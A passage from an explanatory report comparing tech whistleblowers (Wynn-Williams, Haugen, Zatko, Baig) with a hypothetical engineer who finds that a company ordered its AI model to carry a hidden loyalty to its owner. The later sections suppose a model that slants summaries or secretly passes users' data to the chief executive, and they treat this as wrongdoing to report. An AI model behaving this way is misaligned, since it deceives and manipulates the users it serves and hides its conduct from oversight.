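Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017. Her severance agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and its executives. She alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that Facebook would repay more than $300,000 she had spent on business travel, including Zuckerberg's hotels, and continue her family's health cover only if she signed.

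When Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir *Careless People* came out in March 2025, Meta called it false and defamatory and obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator that stopped her promoting it. Each breach could cost her up to $50,000, according to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"*. At a literary festival in 2026, she sat silently on stage while others discussed the book. The order doesn't bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

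She sued in June 2026 to overturn the order. Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). On 4 September a federal judge ruled against her without deciding whether the book was true. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she had waived her right to go to court by taking part in the arbitration for more than a year. The order still appears to be in force.

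Zatko's agreement also restricted what he could say, but it expressly left him free to go to the government and Congress. Wynn-Williams was still able to testify to a Senate subcommittee after the arbitrator's order. The practical danger for the engineer is signing a severance agreement in the weeks after a dismissal, when money is short. Such an agreement can't lawfully stop a report to the SEC, but it could make an interview about the hidden loyalty ruinously expensive.

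### Comparing them with the engineer

The table leaves out Wynn-Williams, whose dispute is about a contract more than a report.

| | Haugen | Zatko | Baig | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Listed | Listed at the time | Listed | Listed or private |
| Main evidence | Internal research | Knowledge from running security | Security tests and his own warnings | The order, the training file and test results |
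| FTC order in force | Yes, but on privacy | Yes, on the subject of his report | Yes, on the subject of his report | Probably none on the subject |
| Alleged conduct of leaders | Knew of harm and did too little | Neglected security and misdescribed it | Ignored warnings and punished him | Ordered the manipulation and hid it |
| Job when first reporting to the SEC | Resigned | Dismissed | Still employed | Still employed, if the engineer acts early |

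All three could describe the problem as a fraud on public shareholders. An engineer at a private developer could not, so consumer deception is a better starting point for them than securities fraud. A company's status can also change. Musk took Twitter private three months after Zatko's disclosure, so its staff lost Sarbanes-Oxley protection. They probably regained it in 2026, when SpaceX, which by then owned the business, listed its shares.

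No FTC order appears to require an AI model to be neutral. Google and Meta are under FTC privacy orders, which could matter if a command model secretly passed users' data to the chief executive but would not cover a slanted summary of a tax bill. The closest substitute is a company's own safety framework under SB 53. If the company violated it, the engineer could cite a specific broken duty, as Zatko did with the FTC order.

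Haugen's documents included tests of the product's behaviour as well as memos, and the experiment with conservative accounts is much like an engineer's test of 1,000 shopping questions. Because Facebook had run the experiment itself, the result showed that the company knew its recommendations drifted towards conspiracy pages, which an outsider's test could not have shown.

The biggest difference between Haugen's case and covert manipulation of an AI model is that she described leaders who tolerated a harm. In CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she said Facebook knew that if it made its algorithm safer, people would spend less time on the site and it would make less money. She also said it reversed some of its safety measures after the 2020 election, though Facebook said it had kept some of them. A company can defend such decisions as trade-offs between competing aims, but a secret instruction to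 favour the owner is much harder to defend.

An order to give a model a hidden loyalty also leaves less evidence. Facebook's researchers had studied these harms for years and shared their findings widely inside the company, so Haugen had tens of thousands of documents to choose from. A chief executive who wanted to keep a hidden loyalty secret might leave only one message and one unlogged file.
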